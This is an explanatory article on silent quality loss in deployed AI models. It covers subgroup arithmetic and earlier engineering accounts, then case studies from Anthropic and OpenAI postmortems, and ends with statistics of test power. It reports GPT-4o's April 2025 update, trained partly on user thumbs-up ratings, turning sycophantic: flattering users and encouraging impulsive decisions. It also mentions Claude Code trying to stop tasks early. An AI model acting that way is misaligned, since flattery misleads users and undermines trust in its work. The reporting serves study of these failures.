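# Subtle Degradation in Deployed Models: Small Accuracy Losses, Reinforced Bias and Errors in Subgroups

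## How can a model be worse than intended and still look healthy?

Subtle degradation in a deployed machine-learning model is a gap between intended and actual performance that does not show in the signals its makers watch. It is a silent failure, meaning that the model answers every request without triggering an error message or an alarm, but gets some answers wrong that it should have got right. The gap may open after launch, when an update or a change in the world makes the model worse. It may also have been there from the first day, unnoticed because nobody measured the cases on which the model does badly.

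Model builders usually measure performance on a test set, which contains cases that they keep out of training and whose true label (the correct answer) they know. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide when one answer is rare. If 2% of patients have a tumour, a model that labels every patient healthy is 98% accurate. Doctors therefore look at sensitivity, the share of actual tumours that the model flags. Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no. Their performance can be measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

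Accuracy, sensitivity and AUC are usually reported as aggregate metrics, each a single number computed over all cases. A subgroup is a set of cases that share a property, such as patient group, language, region or type of request. A recommender system is a model that chooses which films, products or posts to show each user, usually by learning from users' past clicks.

### Service signals and quality signals

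People who run an online service monitor its uptime (whether it is running), latency (how long it takes to answer) and error rate (the fraction of requests that end in an error). Software collects these numbers automatically at every request, with little overhead. None of them depends on the content of the answer. If a chatbot takes 400 milliseconds to tell a customer the refund policy, its latency and error rate are the same whether the policy it gives is right or wrong.

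*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Functionality monitoring is much harder because checking an answer requires a true label, and after deployment true labels often come late, cost money or never arrive. Participants in the institute's workshops named the lack of good reference data as a barrier. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

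Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a fault that falls between the two kinds of signal. They were testing a gateway, the software that passes requests from applications to several companies' language models. When two processes served the same conversation at once, each read the conversation history, added its new turn, called the model and wrote the history back. Whichever wrote second overwrote the other's turn, and the model then answered from an incomplete record. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and latency, error rate and server health showed no sign of the fault. An ordinary operator would not have been running the benchmark Pandey and Singh used, which scored how consistently the model kept up its assigned persona. They noticed the fault only because those scores dropped when traffic was heavy.

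### The arithmetic of an average

Measuring quality directly does not settle the matter, because an aggregate metric can barely move while a small group of cases goes badly wrong. Divide all cases into subgroups that do not overlap. Let w be a subgroup's share of the cases and a its accuracy. Then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of the data. If the shares stay fixed, a drop in one subgroup's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by the size of the drop times that subgroup's share.

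If a model is 90% accurate in every subgroup, and its accuracy then falls to 60% in one that makes up 5% of cases, its overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, to 88.5% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60%). The error rate in that subgroup rises from one in ten to four in ten.

The drop is even smaller when the fault is rarer. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and lowers their accuracy from 80% to 40%. Average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 points. On a service with a million requests a day, the fault affects 8,000 requests, and wrong answers among them rise from 1,600 to 4,800. If the model is also 80% accurate on everything else, total daily errors rise from 200,000 to 203,200. That 1.6% increase is easy to miss, even though errors tripled among the affected requests.

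The same sum also works backwards. An observed drop in the average fits many different underlying faults, and here are four that would each cost exactly half a point:

| Share of cases affected | Loss of accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 50 points |

The average can also hide a loss in one subgroup when gains elsewhere cancel it. If a subgroup with 5% of cases loses 30 points while the other 95% gain about 1.6, the overall score stays the same. An update that helps the common cases can therefore break a rare one and still look like an improvement. The average can also change when only the mix of cases does. If the subgroup at 60% accuracy grows from 5% to 15% of cases, the overall score falls from 88.5% to 85.5%, although the model is just as accurate on each kind of case.

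Overall sensitivity is also a weighted average of the subgroups' sensitivities, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the cases that really have the condition. This doesn't hold for AUC, because AUC compares pairs of cases, and the two cases in a pair can come from different subgroups.

### Four patterns

Silent losses of quality come in at least four patterns, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

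A small loss of accuracy across all inputs lowers the average score by the full size of the loss. But a loss of a point or two is hard to detect, because scores on a test set of ordinary length vary by about that much anyway. According to Pandey and Singh, possible causes include unannounced changes that language-model providers make to save capacity, such as sending traffic to a smaller version of the model, or quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run.

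A large loss on a few requests typically comes from the systems around the model. When conversation turns vanished, for example, only conversations with overlapping requests were affected. Users who encounter such a fault get plainly bad answers, but most users don't encounter it, and a developer who repeats the request may get a good answer. Faults of this kind affected some users of Anthropic's assistant Claude in 2025.

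A model can make lasting errors on a subgroup without getting worse over time, because it may have learned the group badly from the start. The score at launch then already includes those errors, so there is no earlier, better score to compare it with. Sometimes the data also has no label marking the group, which researchers call hidden stratification.

A bias that grows through feedback differs from all of these because the data change along with the model. A recommender system shows popular films more often, users click on what they see, and the next version learns from those clicks that people prefer popular films. If the team also judges the new version by clicks, the evaluation data have shifted in the same direction as the model, and the score may even go up.

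The patterns can overlap in a single system. An apparent small loss everywhere may be the average of a large loss in one language and none in the rest. Only a breakdown by subgroup can distinguish the two cases.

### Earlier accounts of the problem

Engineers described much of this before large language models existed. Technical debt is a software engineering term for the future maintenance work a team takes on when it builds something quickly. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems gather an extra kind of debt, which sits in the connections between parts and "compounds silently". Their rule of thumb is that changing anything changes everything, because a model mixes its inputs together and altering one can change how much weight it gives to all the others.

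Their best example, to my mind's eye of a working system, is an improvement that does harm.

A model may take as input a number that another team produces and that runs, say, 10% too high. In training, the model learns to compensate. If the other team later corrects the number, the model keeps compensating, which introduces an error into its predictions even though the model is unchanged and its input is more accurate.

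Sculley and colleagues also described feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it later learns from. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through their effects on the world, as when one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. They wrote that loops are harder to notice when they work gradually, which can happen when the team seldom updates the model.

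Because tests of individual components cannot prove that such a system works in a changing world, they recommended monitoring it live, starting with a simple comparison of predicted and observed labels. If 10% of borrowers default, the model should predict default for about 10%. They acknowledged that a model could pass this check by ignoring its inputs and predicting the average default rate for every borrower. They therefore recommended making the comparison separately along various dimensions of the data, so that the overall average does not hide errors in subgroups.

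*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem that Microsoft engineers met in cloud infrastructure. It defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy. Typically, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends a regular "I am alive" message still works. Gray failures of this sort tend to get worse until the whole system goes down and the observer detects the problem. A memory leak is the standard example. Degraded models lack that rough safeguard, because being two points less accurate than intended does not make a model crash.

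In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2019) describes how the problem can begin during training. Ordinary code usually stops with an error when it is broken, but a misconfigured neural network will mostly "train but silently work a bit worse". Suppose a programmer adds mirrored copies to a set of training images but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored images and flip its predictions for them, so it still performs fairly well and the mistake stays in the code.

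In another of Karpathy's examples, a programmer caps the wrong quantity during training. Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on each example, and then gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust the model. Programmers often cap the gradients to keep training stable. If they cap the loss by mistake, the network ignores outliers, because small adjustments to the model no longer change the loss of any example above the cap. If those outliers come mostly from one rare kind of case, this one-line mistake would cause a lasting subgroup error while average accuracy still looked respectable.

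### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, names and formally defines what these cases share. It considers the set of measurements a team has in place, which may include loss curves, test scores and production alerts, each with a range of values that is normal when nothing is wrong. A system shows evaluation blindness towards a type of failure if it is failing in that way while every measurement in the set stays within its normal range, give or take some tolerance. As long as the set stays the same, the expected time to detection is infinite. People discover the failure when somebody adds a measurement, reads the outputs directly or suffers visible harm.

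The definition leads to a distinction between incidental and structural blindness. Blindness is incidental if a measurement computed from the available signals would have revealed the failure but nobody had set it up, and structural if no measurement computed from those signals could have revealed it. A clinic that has the true labels and records each patient's age, but never computes accuracy by age, has an incidental problem. If it has no true labels and nothing else in its records changes when the model errs, the problem is structural, and the clinic must collect another kind of data to detect the errors. Bajaj judges most of the failures in three of her classes (model drift, integration and evaluation) to be incidental, which is the more hopeful finding because the remedy is to add a known check.

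The distinction between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The code used an average over a whole sequence of text where the method required a separate value for each token, or piece of a word. Training loss fell as usual, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. But the paper also lists auditing the per-token values as a way to find the bug, and a training run can compute those values. Whether a failure counts as structural therefore depends on how broadly "available" is defined.

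### What the 53% figure measures

Bajaj also collected 50 incidents. Of these, 36 come from verifiable public sources and 14 are composites she built from anonymised company experience. Her main result excludes the composites. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The share of silent failures varies widely by type. None of the four infrastructure incidents was silent, compared with 8 of 13 in safety and compliance, 4 of 10 in integration and 2 of 4 in model drift. All five evaluation failures were silent, which follows from Bajaj's definition of that class as a breakdown of the measuring equipment itself. Excluding that class, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

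Neither number measures the rate at which AI systems fail silently, because Bajaj selected the incidents for documented harm. They come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own postmortems and the technology press. A small failure, one that an alert caught in ten minutes, or a two-point loss that nobody noticed seldom leaves a court record. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report similarly complained that incident monitoring in general depends heavily on news coverage.

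The labels are also one person's judgement. A second annotator sorted 20 of the incidents into classes of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but he did not check whether they were silent. It can be hard to decide whether an incident was silent or delayed. An unannounced change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023, which developers reported on forums after about a week, is labelled silent. *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, is labelled "delayed", with detection after two days, although according to the paper's introduction no alert fired there either.

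Many of the incidents, such as invented court decisions, are gross errors rather than subtle losses of quality. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon fits the definition of evaluation blindness because auditors treated its output as the truth, but it provides little evidence about how often a model loses a few points of accuracy.

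Other collections show how much the share of silent failures depends on how incidents are selected. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents that one language-model service at Microsoft logged between April and June 2025. Automatic checks caught 115 of them, about 74%, before a customer reported anything. Most were server errors, timeouts or capacity shortages, which service signals are meant to catch, and only about five involved invalid outputs.

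At the other extreme, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) analysed 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system, all of them silent because the study included only silent failures. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. In one failure, an error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the language model turned it into a confident report on a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened.

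About a quarter of the incidents in a provider's own log escaped automatic detection, as did about half of those in public records of harm and, because of how the study was designed, all of those in Wu's study. None of the three sources includes failures that nobody has yet discovered.

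## What happened when AI assistants quietly got worse?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have published accounts of periods when their products gave worse answers than intended. The faults were in the servers, the software around a model, or a model's training. The best accounts give dates, causes and the share of requests affected, details that outsiders rarely see.

### Claude in August and September 2025

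In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

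The earliest was a routing error. On 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers on those servers, though Anthropic did not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

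About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The errors were not independent, however, because routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore had whole conversations go badly while others saw nothing unusual. The error rate also depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

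The output corruption was easier to see. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally assigned high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. A user who asked in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled back the change.

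The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token, then drawing one at random using those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software first narrows the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. This requires ranking the tokens, and because a large model is spread across tens of chips, the chips must exchange data to rank them.

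In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from this ranking. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two steps that should have matched could give different results for the top token. Suppose, for illustration, that the token's exact probability is 0.7012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.7031. If one step records 0.7031 as the maximum and a later step keeps only tokens that reach it, the later step, working at 32 bits, reads the top token as 0.7012 and drops it. The engineers added a workaround.

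On 26 August 2025 they deployed code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. An operation called approximate top-k quickly finds the most probable tokens, and it should make mistakes only among the least probable of them. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could omit the top token altogether. If that token had a probability of 95%, the model had to choose from tokens that should have had a combined probability of only 5%. Sculley and colleagues had warned in 2015 that correcting an error can do harm when another part of the system has come to depend on it.

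The bug appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on its small model Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that back too as a precaution.

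### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check the results, and releases each change to a small group first. These checks did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that gets one token wrong and then corrects itself still receives full credit on a benchmark that marks only the final answer, but a user reading the reply sees the error. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance from run to run.

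The routing error needs a different explanation. Anthropic did not publish how far accuracy fell on the affected requests, but the earlier worked example assumed a drop of 40 points. With that drop, Sonnet 4's average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.3 points in early August but by 6.4 points in the worst hour. A loss that large is not hard to measure on the affected traffic. Anthropic ran its evaluations regularly, but it did not run them continuously on production systems, which it promised to start doing.

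Privacy rules slowed the search as well. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures users described. The reports they did receive described different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

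Anthropic's early public notices were less complete than the postmortem, and the first one understated the problem. On 9 September its status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs, both resolved, and described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The entry left out the output corruption, although engineers had rolled it back a week earlier. On 12 September the company added that one of the two bugs had also affected Opus 3.

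### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next episode involved changes to the harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions, tools, memory and settings, and not to the models themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three such changes. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed no problem, and a test run through that interface would not have detected one.

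On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The setting governs how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. At high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic made the change deliberately and announced it in a dialog box. It had measured the loss but misjudged how much it would matter to users. Although Anthropic added notices showing people how to change the setting, most stayed on medium. It restored high effort on 7 April.

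The 26 March change to Claude Code contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. After an hour without activity, the servers no longer hold the conversation in their cache and have to process it again from the start. To reduce this processing, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its plan, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also forced the servers to reprocess text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unexpectedly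 fast.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code daily. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, which a short test never produces. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

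The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April.

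The 3% figure calls for some caution. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give its size or say whether it meant three percentage points or 3% of the score. Some scores fall by chance, so a company that runs many evaluations and reports the one that fell will tend to overstate the loss. (The next section covers how large a drop chance can produce.) Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. Either way, the weeks of clean results had shown only that the line did no harm on the tasks in the original set.

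### What the session logs could establish

Complaints about Claude Code had been building for weeks by then. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers found the model worse at following instructions and more likely to make mistakes in complex work, and linked this to the lower effort setting. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that her team had analyzed months of logs and found a decline starting in February.

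The analysis drew on the logs of a developer, Ben Vanik, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression*. Vanik posted it in full as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and explained that Claude had written it from his data. It covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files between 30 January and 1 April. Its clearest measure is the number of files Claude read for each edit it made, which fell from 6.6 in the two weeks to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same span, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

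Anthropic's postmortem confirms that the central complaint was broadly right but explains little of the data behind it. Claude Code did get worse in March, and two of the three causes left the model with less reasoning to work with. However, reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest change Anthropic admitted. Vanik also wrote that his sessions ran at maximum effort, in which case the lower default did not apply to them. The deletion bug began only six days before his data end, and the length limit came later still.

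A better candidate explanation for February came from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in a reply to the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026). He wrote that Opus 4.6 had arrived on 9 February with "adaptive thinking" as the default, a mode in which the model's output, rather than a fixed budget, determines how long it reasons. The timing fits well, since Vanik's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February and his estimates for late February are 67% lower. However, Cherny described the new mode as generally an improvement, and Anthropic's postmortem does not list it among the causes. Whether the mode harmed long engineering sessions like Vanik's is still unknown.

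Other inferences in the analysis do not hold up. It links the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, and Vanik suspected that Anthropic hid it to conceal a cut in reasoning. Cherny answered that the update changed only the display. Vanik's own estimates support Cherny's answer. They are based on the length of a signature stored with each block of reasoning. While both the signature and the text were visible, their lengths were closely correlated (0.97). By this measure, a typical block had about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all reasoning was visible, and about 600 after 12 March, when none was.

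Another inference in the analysis is that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to server load, because the typical length of reasoning varied more from hour to hour once the text was hidden. The longest hourly median rose from 2.6 to 8.8 times the shortest. But the two highest medians come from 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., which had only 13 and 50 blocks, and without them the ratio is again 2.6.

Two of the most widely repeated figures are even weaker evidence. A filter that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik built the filter in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero can't serve as a baseline. The analysis also shows 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, for about the same number of prompts from Vanik. But it lists 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests for February, and each prompt needs at least one request,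 so the February request count is almost certainly incomplete. In any case, Vanik had gone from running at most three sessions at once to running ten or more.

In his reply on 6 April, Cherny defended medium effort as the best compromise for most users, but Anthropic dropped it the next day. He did not mention the bug that deleted reasoning, which was live at the time, presumably because the team had not yet identified it. In a link post on 24 April, the blogger Simon Willison concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). A second Fortune article (2026) described users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier answers.

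Some complaints remained unanswered. InfoQ (2026) noted that Reddit users had objected to Claude Code handing subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model, a practice Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss. Another user thought it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

### Codex in October 2025

OpenAI's programming assistant Codex drew similar complaints after the model GPT-5-Codex launched in September 2025. OpenAI's own usage and its main product metrics showed no decline, but the company assigned engineers to investigate full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux (credited as Tibo) and the Codex team, reports that the engineers found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

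To investigate, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on for some users) and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. One group spent a week solely on proposing and testing explanations. The engineers also trained models to predict from the properties of requests whether users would keep using Codex. The models gave weak evidence that some older hardware was a factor. That hardware also did slightly worse in direct tests, and OpenAI took it out of service.

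The most clear-cut bug was in constrained sampling, a technique that restricts which tokens a model may produce so that its output keeps a required format. The bug led the model to produce sequences unlike those in its training data, and it sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom closely resembles Claude's stray Thai characters, although the causes were unrelated.

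Part of the trouble came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which is called compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users were also connecting more external tools, while Codex performed better with simple setups in OpenAI's tests. A developer whose projects grew over the autumn could therefore have got worse results from an unchanged model.

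The team found no large fault, though that doesn't prove there was none. It evaluated successive versions of the Codex program and found no loss of performance. It also tested two months of prompt changes and ruled them out, and it found two extra newline characters in the description of the model's tools but concluded that they made no difference. These results are reasonably good evidence against a general decline in the cases the evaluations cover, but weaker evidence about long, messy sessions, where users were most likely to notice trouble.

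### GPT-4o and the limits of user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that scored well on the company's usual measures but made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

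A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. During the last stage of training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

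Before release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the model.

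The A/B test counted thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of reaction that the training had just begun to reward. If people sometimes reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do better in a test based on their ratings. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the problem was what the test measured, not the imprecision that makes a noisy benchmark fail.

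OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

### Incidents since May 2026

OpenAI disclosed much less about a fault in May 2026. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the log from OpenAI's status-page entry of the same name, shows that OpenAI began investigating reports of worse performance "for some users" at 16:11 UTC on 15 May. It applied a remedy about eight hours later and declared full recovery early on 17 May. Sottiaux wrote on X that the team had "found and fixed two issues" that could explain about 48 hours of reduced capability in Codex, as Editor J reported in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Neither statement explained what the issues were or how many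 people they affected, and no formal postmortem followed. OpenAI has therefore confirmed a decline in quality, but outsiders cannot tell whether the causes resembled any of those described above.

The evidence from the second half of 2026 is thinner. On 27 October, OpenAI opened a status entry called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), covering three parts of its programming interface. The opening notice describes a "potential issue" without giving a cause or the share of requests affected. This confirms that OpenAI was investigating, but not that the model had become less accurate, since companies also use "degraded performance" for slow or failed responses.

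User complaints without such confirmation are weaker evidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, people describe Codex as unbearably slow or stuck in the middle of a task, which may be unrelated to the quality of its answers. A November 2026 reader poll about Google's Gemini relied on people who chose to respond. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such polls, and they have rarely tried the same task on the old and new versions.

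Impressions also shift for reasons unrelated to the model. In the Hacker News discussion of Laurenzo's complaint, one developer found that his messages to Claude contained more than twice as many expletives as before. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," he wrote. Other heavy users of Claude Code in the discussion had noticed no decline, which several attributed to breaking their work into small steps. One suspected that the complainants' code had become harder to maintain after their agents added so much of it so quickly.

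Specific complaints are far more useful than numerous ones. A count of complaints has to be compared with the usual count, and Anthropic twice could not tell at first whether the number was above normal. A report that a sentence switched to Korean halfway through needs no such comparison, and it gives engineers somewhere to start looking. Anthropic said that users who sent reproducible examples made its 2026 repairs possible. After OpenAI's engineers found the constrained-sampling bug, they could attribute the reported language switches to it.

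### What the cases share, and what they leave out

Nearly all of these faults came from attempts to improve something. Engineers were trying to shorten waits, save computing power, correct a rounding problem, trim wordy answers or make better use of feedback. The changes then passed the checks that the companies had in place. How long the faults lasted varied a great deal:

| Fault | Time in use | Share affected, where published |
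|---|---|---|
| Claude: routing error | 30 days until the first fix | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: output corruption | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | – |
| Claude: compiler fault | 9 days (Haiku 3.5), 17 days (Opus 3) | – |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 34 days | – |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 days | – |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | – |
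| Codex: constrained sampling | – | under 0.25% of sessions |
| ChatGPT: sycophantic GPT-4o | 5 days, including the rollback | – |
| Codex: GPT-5.5 fault | about 2 days | – |

A change that reached every ChatGPT user at once lasted five days, while an error that initially affected one request in 125 lasted a month. This is consistent with discovery depending on enough people noticing the same problem. The lower effort setting is the exception, because Anthropic knew about it all along and had to be persuaded to change it.

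In both Claude episodes, several faults also overlapped. Different users saw different symptoms and most saw none, so the complaints seemed contradictory and looked like noise. Tests added to the confusion because they were run under different conditions from the customers'. After these episodes, both companies moved more of their staff to the public version of their product.

Companies write long public explanations mainly when customers are already angry, so these cases don't show that users usually find such faults first. Companies rarely write one for a fault that an automatic check catches within the hour, and never for a fault that nobody notices. The published cases are therefore mostly faults that were bad enough to cause an outcry and understood well enough for the company to explain.

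The companies also choose what to disclose. Only two of the nine faults in the table have a published share of affected requests or sessions, and only the length limit has a measured loss of quality. Anthropic has the most entries, which may reflect its willingness to publish as much as the reliability of its products. Each company also has an interest in how customers interpret the faults. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true of the models while the product around them changes, a distinction that makes little difference to customers who see only the answers. Anthropic made such a change when it lowered the default effort, partly to make users' allowances last longer.

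## How small a loss of accuracy can a test detect?

Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. A test's noise depends mainly on how many questions it has and how the tester compares two models. Both effects are easy to calculate.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of all questions of a certain kind. It will seldom score exactly 80% on a test of 1,000 such questions, because some sets of questions happen to be easier than others. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points.

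If a tester scores an old and a new version of the model on separate sets of 1,000 questions, chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.8 points. A measured loss of 2 points is barely more than one standard error. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would still score at least 2 points lower about 13% of the time.

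That 13% is a p-value, the probability of a loss at least as large as the observed one if the model's true accuracy has not changed. Testers usually call a loss significant when the p-value is below 5%, which here would require the new version to score 2.9 points lower. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real loss of a given size. This test has a power of only 30% for a 2-point loss.

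### Why only flips matter

In practice, testers nearly always give both versions the same questions. They can then make a paired comparison, matching the two versions' results question by question. Each question falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | d | b |
| **Old version wrong** | c | a |

With N questions, the old version's accuracy is (d + b)/N and the new version's is (d + c)/N, so the loss is (b − c)/N. The numerator depends only on the flips, the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

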